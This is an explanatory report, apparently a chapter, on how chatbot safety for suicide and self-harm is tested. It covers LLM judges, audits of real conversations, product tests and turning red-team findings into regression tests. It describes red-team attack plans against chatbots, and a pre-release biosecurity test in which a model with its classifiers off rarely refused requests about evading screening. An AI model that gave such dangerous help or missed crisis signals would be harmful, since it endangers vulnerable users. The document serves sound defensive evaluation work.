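DistressBench needed more than 1.5 million verdicts, far too many for clinicians to make. Testers therefore calibrate an LLM judge by comparing it with clinicians on a sample, then use it to grade the rest. Rein and colleagues compared LLM judges with three clinicians on 75 of DistressBench's 718 conversations, with replies from four models, and chose the panel of three judges that agreed best with the clinicians.

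The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead, because raters who nearly always say "no" will often agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. As with Krippendorff's alpha, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

The clinicians agreed on 89.5% of verdicts about resources. Replies met these criteria 64% of the time, so two raters guessing at that rate would agree in 0.64² + 0.36² = 54% of cases, and kappa is about 0.77. The clinicians agreed on 92.8% of verdicts about disclaimers, but replies met those criteria only 5% of the time, which raises chance agreement to 90.5% and lowers kappa to about 0.24 (0.27 before rounding). A reader who saw only the kappas would wrongly conclude that the clinicians often disagreed about disclaimers.

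Gwet's AC1 is a similar statistic that is more reliable when most conversations get the same rating on a criterion. Its values for the two dimensions are 0.81 and 0.92. Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used AC1 for the same reason in *HealthBench-Psych*, a set of 610 mental health conversations drawn from an OpenAI benchmark. A careful report gives the raw agreement, the base rate and at least one corrected statistic.

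Across all criteria, the DistressBench panel agreed with individual clinicians more (kappa 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.64). The panel takes a majority vote of three judges, which smooths out individual errors, so its higher kappa doesn't mean it is more expert than the clinicians.

K-Bench has a similar problem in reverse. Its judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge was more consistent than individual clinicians, but it is easier to match a consensus than another clinician's answer. Suppose every clinician is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. Two clinicians would agree 82% of the time, but one clinician would match the majority of three others 88% of the time, despite being no more accurate than they are.

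Overall agreement also hides lower agreement on particular judgments. K-Bench's judge matched the consensus on the severity of suicide risk only 77.5% of the time. In SAFE-Teen, the judge matched the clinician majority on 91% of verdicts, but most of these were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 verdicts where one did apply, Krippendorff's alpha was a modest 0.66. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compared three judges with clinicians on replies to users with psychosis. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 overall, but from 0.34 to 1.00 on single criteria.

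The direction of the errors also matters. Bentley and colleagues found that the most common disagreement between VERA-MH's judge and a clinician was the judge giving the worst rating where the clinician had given the best.

### What agreement cannot prove

Agreement shows that a judge applies a rubric roughly as clinicians do, but the rubric itself may be poor. Clinicians who rated DistressBench replies also noted whether they would send each one. On average, the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, compared with 58.2% for those they wouldn't. The gap is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which replies to send, so it remains unclear whether a higher score means a better reply.

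Clinicians may also lack a shared standard for a judge to match. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute training session. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the replies. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among those they disagreed on most.

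The psychiatrists disagreed most on how well a reply set boundaries. One gave 92% of the replies a 2 because they didn't say outright that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Both standards are reasonable, but averaging the two psychiatrists' scores gives a result that reflects neither.

Narrower criteria reduce this kind of disagreement. DistressBench's disclaimer criteria assess much the same things as the boundaries scale, yet clinicians agreed on more than nine in ten verdicts. Judd and colleagues reanalysed the ratings behind the five-behaviour checklist from the first section and found a kappa of 0.82 for naming a specific resource and 0.64 for recognising the risk. Raters can easily see whether a reply includes a phone number, but recognition is harder to grade unless the rubric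 states whether the reply must name the danger or can just act on it.

But a narrow criterion lets whoever writes the rubric choose between the psychiatrists' views without resolving their disagreement. The high agreement in scoring afterwards can make that choice look like a consensus. Test makers should publish who made such choices and what the dissenters thought.

Judges also differ in strictness. Three judges in HealthBench-Psych ranked 20 models in almost the same order, but Gemini 2.5 Flash was noticeably more generous than the other two. When Rein and colleagues regraded the models' replies with a different panel, the order hardly changed, but the median score dropped from 71.4% to 66.6%. A company with a pass mark of 70% would have passed the median model with one panel and failed it with the other. Rankings are therefore more trustworthy than pass marks, and a team that changes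 its judge has to regrade the old replies before comparing scores. Research reviewed in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) shows that LLM judges can also favour longer answers or their own output. Rein and colleagues found no important favouritism towards the judges' own model families.

### Repeated runs, averages and worst cases

A chatbot can answer the same message well one time and badly the next because it chooses its words partly at random. Turning the randomness down doesn't remove it. Across DistressBench's three runs, each model gave identical final replies in no more than about a tenth of the conversations. Overall scores varied by at most 1.3 percentage points, but a steady average can still include a few very bad replies.

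Suppose one chatbot scores 95% in nine runs of a case, then gives dangerous information in the tenth and scores 10%. Its average is 86.5%. Another chatbot scores 80% every time. Averaging ranks the first chatbot higher, although the second is safer. Worst-case scoring, which counts only the worst run, ranks the second higher.

SAFE-Teen uses a form of worst-case scoring. Its simulated conversations split at a chosen point, and the teenager behaves differently in each branch, for example by accepting or declining help. A chatbot that fails a criterion in any branch fails it for the whole scenario. Across 18 chatbots, the failure rate was 43.3% with no special instructions and 24.9% with a system prompt identifying the user as a teenager and instructing the chatbot to put safety first.

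In matched branches without that prompt, the failure rate was 19.9% when the teenager accepted help and 23.7% when they declined, about half the worst-case figure. These branches cover only part of the test, but they give an idea of how much the scoring rule matters.

The added prompt had no such effect on the failures closest to suicide and self-harm. Chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect suicide risk in 52% of cases with or without the prompt, and the failure rate on self-harm stayed near 75%. Averaging all 22 SAFE-Teen criteria would have made the prompt look much more effective than it was.

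Worst-case scores tend to get worse as the number of runs increases. A chatbot that gives a harmful reply in 2% of runs has an 18% chance of giving at least one in 10 runs and a 45% chance in 30, so comparisons are fair only when every chatbot gets the same number of runs. It makes sense to average scores for the supportive parts of a rubric, where small lapses are tolerable, and to report the worst run for harmful content.

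### When a test finds no failures

A clean result doesn't mean that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and 300 lower the bound to about 1%. The 30 runs per high-severity case in the previous section's example, even if all are clean, are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10%. Showing that a new version is better than an old one can take even more runs.

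The rule counts only runs in which the failure could have happened. If a product handles 500 conversations without missing a crisis, but only 10 of them involve one, the relevant n is 10 and the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. The runs also have to be independent and drawn from the situations that the claim covers. Three hundred clean runs of one message bound the failure rate only for that wording. If the judge catches only 80% of real failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

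### False alarms at realistic base rates

Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of conversations that involve real risk. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations in which the safeguard raises no alarm. Suppose prevalence is 1%, recall is 95% and specificity is 99%. Of 10,000 conversations, 100 involve risk, and the safeguard catches 95 of them. It also raises an alarm in 1% of the other 9,900, so 99 of its 194 alarms, about half, are false.

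The same safeguard would have had a precision of 99% on a test set in which half the conversations involved risk. Precision from a balanced test set therefore does little to predict how a product will behave. Testers should report recall and specificity, then calculate precision at a realistic prevalence.

Real prevalence may be well below 1%. OpenAI's estimate in the first section was 0.15% of weekly users. At that prevalence, only about one alarm in eight would be correct, and specificity would have to reach 99.86% for half of alarms to be correct. The share of conversations is probably even lower, because the estimate counts users.

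The same arithmetic applies to the LLM judge. If 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and the judge has a recall of 95% and a specificity of 99%, it will flag 194 replies in 10,000 when only 100 are harmful. The reported failure rate would be nearly double the true one, and about half of the flagged replies would be the judge's mistakes. That share grows as the chatbot becomes safer, so people should read the flagged replies before a developer publishes a rate or tries to fix the chatbot.

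## Do test results predict failures in real use?

A test can mislead because its users are invented and often push harder than most people would, or because it covers only part of the product. Researchers who reach a model through an API (a programming interface) see its replies, but not the app's crisis banner, its memory of earlier conversations or its alerts to parents.

Both gaps can also make a chatbot look better than it is. Invented users can be easier to understand than real ones, as an earlier section showed. A banner in the app can make up for a poor reply, but the app can also add failures. Common Sense Media's testers were an hour into a conversation about disordered eating when ChatGPT asked them to rate it on the App Store, a failure that no test of the model alone would have found.

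### An audit of 20,000 conversations

The best way to close both gaps is to examine how a finished product responded to real users, as Stamatis and colleagues did in their audit of the mental health chatbot Ash. They counted a failure only when a user showed signs of suicidal thoughts or non-suicidal self-injury (NSSI) and neither the classifier's banner nor the conversational model's reply provided crisis resources.

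The researchers drew 10,000 conversations at random from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. An LLM judge checked each one four times for signs of risk. In September, a conversation moved to the next step if even one of the four checks flagged it. That produced more false alarms than the clinicians could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags.

They then excluded the flagged conversations that the classifier had also caught, because those users had already seen a banner. Two psychologists read the rest, and a third settled their disagreements.

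| Step | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| LLM judge flagged | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Classifier had also caught | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Clinicians read | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Clinicians confirmed risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Conversational model gave resources | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| User got no resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier therefore missed 80 conversations with confirmed risk and caught at most 456, so its miss rate among flagged conversations was at least 80 / (80 + 456), or about 15%. The true rate is probably higher, because clinicians never checked the 456 and some were presumably false alarms. If a quarter were false alarms, the miss rate would be 80 / 422, or 19%.

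The conversational model gave crisis resources in 77 (96%) of the 80 conversations that the classifier missed. Testing only the classifier would therefore have made Ash look much more dangerous than it was, but evaluators still needed the classifier's results to see how much Ash depended on the model.

A second layer helps only if it succeeds where the first one fails. Two layers that each miss 15% of cases would together miss about 2% if their errors were independent, but still 15% if they missed the same cases. Ash's layers work differently enough to complement each other, as the case of the private symbols showed. But they aren't interchangeable, because a classifier alarm also puts Ash into a mode where its replies are monitored more closely for up to five turns, and the 77 users didn't get that extra monitoring.

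Stamatis and colleagues report an overall failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 out of 800 conversations. Clinicians found no risk in 264 of these, so there was nothing to miss. Excluding them raises the rate to 3 out of 536, or 0.56%, which is again a minimum.

All three failures involved NSSI. One was the ambiguous abbreviation described earlier. In another, the user promised to contact someone but didn't get a hotline number until two sessions later. In the third, the chatbot calmed a user's urge to self-harm without naming a service. That user had received crisis resources a week earlier and said in feedback that the conversation had helped.

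In the January 2026 version of the paper, Stamatis and colleagues described these three conversations as edge cases more than true misses. The newer version counts all three as failures, which is the better choice for a company auditing its own product. Because the audit measured only whether users received resources, the third conversation may have been good care, and some of the 77 successes may have been poor replies that happened to include a phone number.

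### The conversations that nobody flagged

The main audit would have missed a failure if the user's wording got past the classifier, the conversational model and the judge. Stamatis and colleagues therefore also had clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 conversations, chosen at random, without seeing the judge's or the classifier's decisions. Six showed risk, and the conversational model had given crisis resources in all six. The judge had flagged those six and five harmless conversations.

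By the rule of three, no failures in 600 conversations means that at most about 0.5% of all conversations contain a risk that Ash leaves without resources. But only six of the 600 contained a risk, so only those six could have failed. For at-risk conversations, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 39%. The judge's perfect recall is just as uncertain, with a 95% interval from 54% to 100%.

Lowering the bound to 1% would take about 300 at-risk conversations. If 1% of conversations involve risk, clinicians would have to read 30,000 to find that many, which is more than the whole audit contained. The researchers therefore needed an LLM judge to narrow the search, even though it misses some kinds of cases.

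The random sample also suggests that the classifier may have missed far more than 15%. Six at-risk conversations in 600 would mean about 200 in the full 20,000, and 80 misses out of 200 would be 40%. But six cases are too few for a reliable estimate. The full set could plausibly contain as many as 430 at-risk conversations, which would put the miss rate at 19%.

The researchers' ties to Ash's maker matter more in the audit than in the benchmark comparison, because the transcripts are private, for good reason, and outsiders can't check them. The audit also covers only people who had agreed to share their data for research. They may trust the chatbot more than other users do and tell it more, which would make their risk easier to detect.

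The audit doesn't establish whether benchmarks predict failures in use, either. The benchmarks mostly counted harmful replies, while the audit counted missing resources, and only one product was tested in both. A proper comparison would need to cover several products and check whether those that do worse in tests also fail more often with real users.

### The crisis banner in ChatGPT Health

Outside researchers rarely have access to real conversations, but they can test a finished product by using it as a customer would. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool for health questions, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests that began two days later through the tool's ordinary web page.

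The researchers mainly tested whether the chatbot told people with medical problems how urgently to seek care, but they also wrote seven scenarios in which someone described suicidal thoughts. They wrote each scenario with and without objective findings, such as laboratory results, which made 14 vignettes. They sent the chatbot 16 variants of each vignette, changing details such as the person's race or adding a friend's reassurance, and recorded whether a "Help is available" banner appeared with a link to the 988 lifeline.

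| Scenario | Banners with objective findings | Banners without them |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts with a method in mind | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Suicidal thoughts after an antidepressant failed | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Passive thoughts in worsening depression | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Four other scenarios | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The banner appeared for 4 of the 14 vignettes. That count overstates how reliably it appears, because one of the four triggered it in only 2 of 16 attempts. Overall, the banner appeared in 41 of the 224 replies, or 18%.

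In the first scenario, adding normal test results made the banner disappear every time, although the person was in just as much danger. In the second, the banner appeared more often with the findings than without them, so medical data doesn't always suppress it.

It is safer to conclude that the banner was erratic than to call the pattern inverted, as Ramaswamy and colleagues do, because the evidence is thin and covers only seven scenarios. They call it inverted because the banner appeared more reliably for someone with no method in mind than for people who had one. But their supplement reports that the banner appeared in 17% of replies to people who had a method in mind, 24% of replies to people with active thoughts but no method, and 6% of replies to people with passive thoughts. The article and the supplement also put one scenario in different groups.

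A user who saw no banner may still have received help. In the first scenario, every reply advised seeing a doctor within 48 hours, which the study's physicians considered acceptable. The banner counts don't include helplines named in the reply itself, so they can't give an end-to-end failure rate like the one the Ash audit aimed for.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was misleading and didn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold. The study's prompts were unusual in that they required a short explanation, a single letter for urgency and a confidence score, and told the chatbot to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

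There is good evidence that a test's answer format affects the medical advice models give. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested five models on an asthma emergency. Three recommended emergency care in every reply when they could answer freely, but in no more than 24% of replies when they had to choose a letter. However, when the researchers gave six models the original study's 60 main vignettes, free answers to patient-style messages were slightly less accurate than answers in the required format (78.7% compared with 81.8%), so the format can make a model look better or worse.

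Their replication couldn't examine the banner because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they tested models through APIs instead. The rigid template may have made the messages look less like a crisis and lowered the total number of banners. But it can't explain all the inconsistency, because scenarios using the same template ranged from no banners to 16 out of 16. The banner results are also from the product's first week, and OpenAI may have changed the banner since.

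### Parental alerts in ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17, on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media had tested ChatGPT that summer and repeated the tests after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts in all. In October it rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18.

To test the alerts, its staff created more than a dozen new teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account before any conversation began. They played four teenagers, two in crises involving suicide or self-harm and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and included explicit disclosures, but no parent account received an alert.

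Alerts did arrive on two accounts that the testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account produced two alerts, the first three hours and the second three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. After the launch, the other account produced two alerts within an hour of testing on the relevant topics. Common Sense Media inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a disclosure is.

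OpenAI gave Common Sense Media a simpler explanation, which is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. The testers found that some of their accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer. They stood by their interpretation but didn't say how many accounts were in each group.

These results can't fully separate the two explanations, because the accounts with weeks of history had also been linked for weeks. The accounts that had passed the three-hour mark and still produced no alerts count against OpenAI's explanation, but how much depends heavily on how many there were. In a better test, researchers would link several new accounts, wait a day and then make the same disclosure on each. They could use a second group of accounts only for homework for several weeks before disclosing anything. If only the accounts with a history of crisis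 conversations produced alerts, Common Sense Media would be right.

Even if OpenAI is right, the delay is a problem for a parent who links the accounts because they are worried that night. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after the testers shared their findings. Common Sense Media reports that some mental health apps designed for teenagers led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

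The group also tested the chatbot's replies. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. ChatGPT gave a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource for 77% of those prompts before the launch and 74% after it. The widely reported finding that it missed more than one in four comes from the 74% figure.

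But the 201 prompts also covered conditions such as depression, psychosis and eating disorders. On suicide and self-harm, ChatGPT gave some resource 88% of the time both before and after the launch, although the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts asked a question, which might have clarified the danger, but afterwards only 13% did.

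OpenAI disputed the results. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reported the company's claim that its larger-scale data showed more hotline resources reaching users under 18 during the same period. Both findings could be true, because hotline messages can increase when more teenagers use the product, when more of them are in crisis, or when the chatbot gives hotline information to users who don't need it. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 questions about ADHD that didn't warrant one. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would need to show the share of at-risk teenagers who got a hotline number, not the total number of messages.

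The tests have weaknesses too. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused the differences in results. The testers didn't measure how well they agreed when scoring replies. Few real teenagers would send hundreds of prompts covering a dozen conditions from one account.

Another test shows that a chatbot's replies are poor evidence of what the rest of the product is doing. Using accounts registered to 19-year-olds, testers said they were 13 and discussed middle school for seven days. ChatGPT acknowledged their stated age in its replies but never turned on the teenage protections. A child could therefore spend a week without the full protections, even if the chatbot's replies acknowledge their age. OpenAI told Fried that its age-prediction system can take up to two weeks, so the test was too short to show that the system never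 works.

### Do adversarial tests exaggerate the danger?

OpenAI's objections to both studies amount to saying that testers create unusual conditions and then report the failures as if they were normal. There is something to this. The failure rate in real use depends on how common each kind of conversation is:

real failure rate = Σ fₛpₛ

Here fₛ is the share of real at-risk conversations that are of kind s, and pₛ is how often the product fails in conversations of that kind. A test can estimate pₛ, but the tester chooses how many conversations of each kind to include. Suppose a product fails in 30% of conversations where the user only hints at danger and 1% of those where the user states it plainly. A test with equal numbers of each would give a failure rate of 15.5%. If users only hinted in 5% of real at-risk conversations, the failure rate in use would be about 2.5%.

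It would be wrong to quote 15.5% as the failure rate in ordinary use. The 30% failure rate for users who only hint still matters, because in this example they are 5% of users but account for 61% of all failures. The assumed 5% could also be far too low, since people who only hint are easy to leave out of the count.

Adversarial testing matters more as a product gains users. Youth AI Safety Institute's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, which describes the method behind the Common Sense Media tests, argues that a failure rate that might be tolerable in a niche product can harm an enormous number of children in one with millions of users. The institute requires products to detect at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. If OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of risk still holds, that is about 1.5 million people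 each week. A safeguard that just met the 95% standard would miss about 75,000 of them.

Suppose a much rarer failure affects one in 10,000 of those people, or 150 a week. A random audit of 20,000 ChatGPT conversations might include about 30 with explicit signs of risk, so it would have roughly a 0.3% chance of including one such failure. Auditors could repeat the audit every month for years without finding the problem, while a red team that suspects the cause can recreate the conditions in an afternoon.

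The failure rates in adversarial tests therefore overstate the danger in real use, but companies should not ignore the failures these tests find. A reproducible failure is real even if the tester had to work to produce it, and a company should decide how urgently to respond based on the failure's severity and the number of people exposed. The company can search its logs for conversations with the same features, which is far more efficient than sampling at random. If it finds none, the failure may be rare, provided the search would have detected it.

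## How does a red-team finding become a regression test?

A regression test is a saved test that developers rerun after every change to check whether a fixed failure has returned. In ordinary software this is simple, because a program mishandles the same input the same way until someone fixes the code. A chatbot, however, may give a dangerous reply in only one of twenty attempts, and a fix for one phrasing may not change how it answers someone who says the same thing in other words. Testers therefore have to turn one bad conversation into a set of related cases and run each case many times.

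In an invented example of a finding, a red-teamer sends the chatbot the message from the first section, which says that they lost their job last week and that their family would be better off without them. The classifier doesn't flag the message, and the chatbot replies with tips on writing a CV.

### From one bad reply to a stored case

The red-teamer records the whole conversation and anything that could have affected it, such as the model version, the system prompt, the type of account and any memory of earlier sessions. They also record the number of attempts, since a failure on the first try suggests a different problem from one on the fiftieth. Next, the red-teamer repeats the conversation unchanged. If the failure recurs in 9 of 30 runs, the failure rate is about 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 49%.

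The team then rates severity by how much harm the reply could do and how many users are likely to get one like it. Missing a hint does less direct harm than giving dangerous information, but it probably happens to far more people. It makes sense to rate harm and frequency separately, because a single combined score could give a low rating to a reply that might contribute to a death, just because such replies are rare.

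To find which layer failed, the team tests them one at a time. It sends the message straight to the classifier, then to the chatbot with the classifier switched off, and then through the finished app. In this example, the classifier scored the message below the threshold and the chatbot missed the hint when tested alone, so each needs its own repair.

A recent biosecurity case shows how one working safeguard can hide the failure of another. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's latest flagship model, which SecureBio began testing on 26 October. With the separate biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading screening. Versions with the full safeguards refused every time, so testing only the finished product would have missed the problem. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October,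 and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. The whole exchange took less than three weeks. However, a perfect score on the test that exposed a problem is weaker evidence than a good score on requests the developer hasn't seen.

The team should write down the expected behaviour before starting on the fix, or it may define success as whatever the fix achieves. For the lost-job message, the classifier should flag the message, and the chatbot should acknowledge the loss and ask directly about suicide. One hint shouldn't be enough to alert a relative. The team should also test a similar but harmless message, such as one from a user who has lost their job and jokes that at least the family will be better off without their packed lunches. That user should get help with the CV without seeing a crisis banner.

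### A fix that learns the words

The team now writes variants that keep the meaning but change the wording. In each one, the user believes others would be better off without them, but the trouble might be debt or illness instead of a lost job, and the message might be long and careful or short and misspelt. A language model can draft these quickly, but someone with clinical training should check them, because a paraphrase can lose the sign of risk, as one of Zhang and Ren's did.

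The team splits the variants into a repair set, which the people fixing the product can read, and a held-out set, which they can't. Variants of the same idea should stay in the same set, because near-copies of one sentence could otherwise land in both. Different people should write the two sets if possible.

Suppose each set has 100 variants and there are 100 harmless twins. The original product fails on 30 variants in each set. The developers read the 30 failures in the repair set and add the phrases that seem most telling to the keyword list. They later discard that fix and retrain the classifier on many varied examples of the same meaning and on harmless messages that use similar words.

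| | Before any fix | After adding phrases | After retraining instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures on the repair set | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| Failures on held-out wording | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| False alarms on harmless twins | 3% | 11% | 4% |

Adding phrases almost eliminated the problem in the repair set, but more than half of it remained on held-out wording because the fix mostly matched specific words. With 100 variants in each set, the 95% intervals run from under 1% to 7% for the repair set and from 11% to 27% for the held-out set, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

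A keyword list produces this result because of how the developers choose the phrases. If c is the share of previously missed messages that contain at least one new phrase, then

new failure rate = old failure rate × (1 − c)

In the repair set, the new phrases match 28 of the 30 missed messages, so c is 93% and failures fall to 2%. A high match rate is expected here because the developers took the phrases from those messages. In the held-out set, the same phrases match only 12 of 30, so c is 40%, which is a better estimate of how the list would do on messages from new users. Some harmless twins also contain the phrases, so the false alarm rate on the twins rises from 3% to 11%.

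Retraining is clearly the better fix, even though it leaves 6% of failures on the repair set and adding phrases leaves only 2%. It performs about as well on wording the developers never saw as on the repair set, and it hardly increases false alarms. Retraining doesn't guarantee these results, though, because a classifier trained on just the 30 missed messages could memorise their wording and have much the same weakness as the phrase list.

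A held-out set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Each time developers see the results and adjust the product, they learn a little about what the set contains, even if they never read its messages. After several rounds, it works like another repair set. A careful team keeps a second held-out set for the release decision and writes new variants after using it.

### Training on failures

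Developers were using hard-to-find cases to improve classifiers before ChatGPT existed. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described OpenAI's moderation system, which covered self-harm, hate, violence and other categories. Dangerous messages are rare, so people who label a random sample spend most of their time on harmless ones. The system used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the messages people label next, and those labels improve the next classifier. Markov and colleagues also used several methods to prevent overfitting, which happens when a model learns accidental features of its training examples.

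Red-teaming can supply the same kind of training data. A tester looks for messages the classifier gets wrong, and the developer labels them and adds them to the next round of training. But a collection of past failures covers only the problems someone has already found. *MindGuard* took a more systematic approach.

MindGuard is a family of classifiers from Sword Health, the company behind the whole-conversation monitor described earlier. In *MindGuard*, Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) first worked with clinical psychologists to define three categories for a user's message: safe, risk of self-harm, and risk of harm to others. The two kinds of harm are separate because clinicians have different duties in each case. The safe category includes harmless messages that can resemble signs of risk, such as descriptions of depression without suicidal thoughts, accounts of past trauma, and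 metaphors like "drowning in work".

The team then wrote about 300 scenarios with input from clinicians. Each specified a patient's background, way of speaking and course of risk, which might escalate, stay ambiguous or subside. One language model played the patient, and another replied as a therapist without access to the scenario. The model that had played the patient then labelled each of the patient's messages five times, using the full set of messages as context, and the majority label was kept. This produced 5,812 labelled messages, 62% of them safe. The finished classifier has no access to later messages, so it had to learn to predict the same labels from the conversation up to that point.

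For the main test, ten psychologists played patients in 25-minute conversations with a chatbot. Three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages from 67 conversations, and all three agreed on 94.4% of them. Because people wrote all of these messages, the test is a fairly demanding check on classifiers trained on synthetic dialogue.

Farinhas and colleagues compared the classifiers using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen risky message higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The false-alarm columns show the share of safe messages flagged when the threshold is low enough to reach the stated recall.

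| Classifier | AUROC | False alarms at 90% recall | False alarms at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindGuard, 8 billion parameters | 0.982 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| MindGuard, 4 billion | 0.981 | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.970 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 0.960 | 8.4% | 13.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 0.795 | 82.2% | 93.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 0.740 | 71.3% | 79.9% |

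The small difference between 0.982 and 0.970 matters at the thresholds a product would use. At 90% recall, the larger MindGuard would wrongly flag about 34 of the 1,092 safe messages, and the larger Llama Guard about 72. Slightly over half of MindGuard's alarms would be correct, compared with about a third of Llama Guard's.

The test contains only about 42 risky messages, about 20 of which concern self-harm, so moving from 90% to 95% recall means catching two more messages. The large gap between the top four classifiers and the bottom two is convincing, but the order within the top four could change with a new set of conversations. The AUROC combines self-harm with harm to others, so it doesn't measure detection of suicide risk alone.

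A second experiment tested whether the classifier improved a chatbot's behaviour. Farinhas and colleagues wrote 145 attack plans, 67 of them about self-harm, and ran each five times. Every conversation began with an ordinary topic, such as stress at work, and introduced a crisis at a set turn. If the classifier flagged the message, the system instructed the chatbot to respond to the danger. An attack succeeded if the chatbot continued with ordinary therapy.

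With no classifier, attacks on the open model GLM-4.6 succeeded 25.1% of the time. Adding the MindGuard classifier cut that to 7.6%. Using gpt-oss-safeguard instead, which has 30 times as many parameters, reduced it by 44%, to about 14%. Replies that engaged with the harmful content fell from 13.7% to 3.3% with MindGuard. Two other chatbots showed the same pattern.

I would give these attack results less weight than the psychologists' test.

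GLM-4.6 simulated the patients in the training data, labelled their messages and later judged whether the attacks had succeeded. MindGuard may therefore have learned GLM-4.6's criteria for danger and scored well partly because the judge applied the same criteria. The attack test also contains no harmless conversations, so it can't reveal false alarms. Farinhas and colleagues call the experiment an illustration, not an exhaustive measure of safety.

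### How many runs does a comparison need?

Because a chatbot's replies vary, a repaired failure can pass a retest by luck. Suppose the old version fails in 2% of runs and the developer wants to notice if the new one fails in 5%. By convention, the test should have a 5% chance of signalling a difference when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. The number of runs each version needs is roughly

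n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here n is 7.84 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more exact formula gives 588, so a team should plan for about 590 independent runs per version. With 100 runs each, it would have only about a one-in-five chance of detecting the rise.

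"Independent" is a demanding condition. A team might get 590 runs by running 59 cases ten times each, but runs of the same case tend to succeed or fail together. If m is the number of runs per case and ρ is the correlation between them, the runs are worth

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ten runs per case and a correlation of 0.3, 590 runs are worth about 160. More cases with fewer runs each would say more about new wording. Running both versions on the same cases also helps, since differences in difficulty between the cases partly cancel out.

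Large suites create false signals too. If a team tests each of 300 cases separately at the 5% level, an unchanged product could produce up to 15 apparent changes at every release, about half of them for the worse. It makes sense to rerun the suspicious cases before attempting a fix, because a real regression will usually reappear and most flukes won't.

### Deciding whether to release

A release threshold defines in advance which results would block a new version. It can be absolute, such as no dangerous information in 300 runs of the most severe cases, or relative, such as no more failures than the previous version.

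A small test can miss a large difference between versions, so finding "no statistically significant difference" doesn't show that the new version meets a relative threshold. Many developers treat it as if it does. It is better to choose the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate and require the data to rule out anything bigger. If both versions have a true failure rate of 2%, ruling out an increase of one percentage point takes about 3,100 runs per version. At the 50 cents a conversation assumed for the coverage grid, that would cost about $1,500 per version, which a large company can easily afford.

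Relative thresholds also allow slow decline. A product's failure rate can rise from 2% to 7% over five releases, one percentage point at a time, without any release differing significantly from the one before it. Developers should therefore compare each new version with the best earlier version as well as the most recent one.

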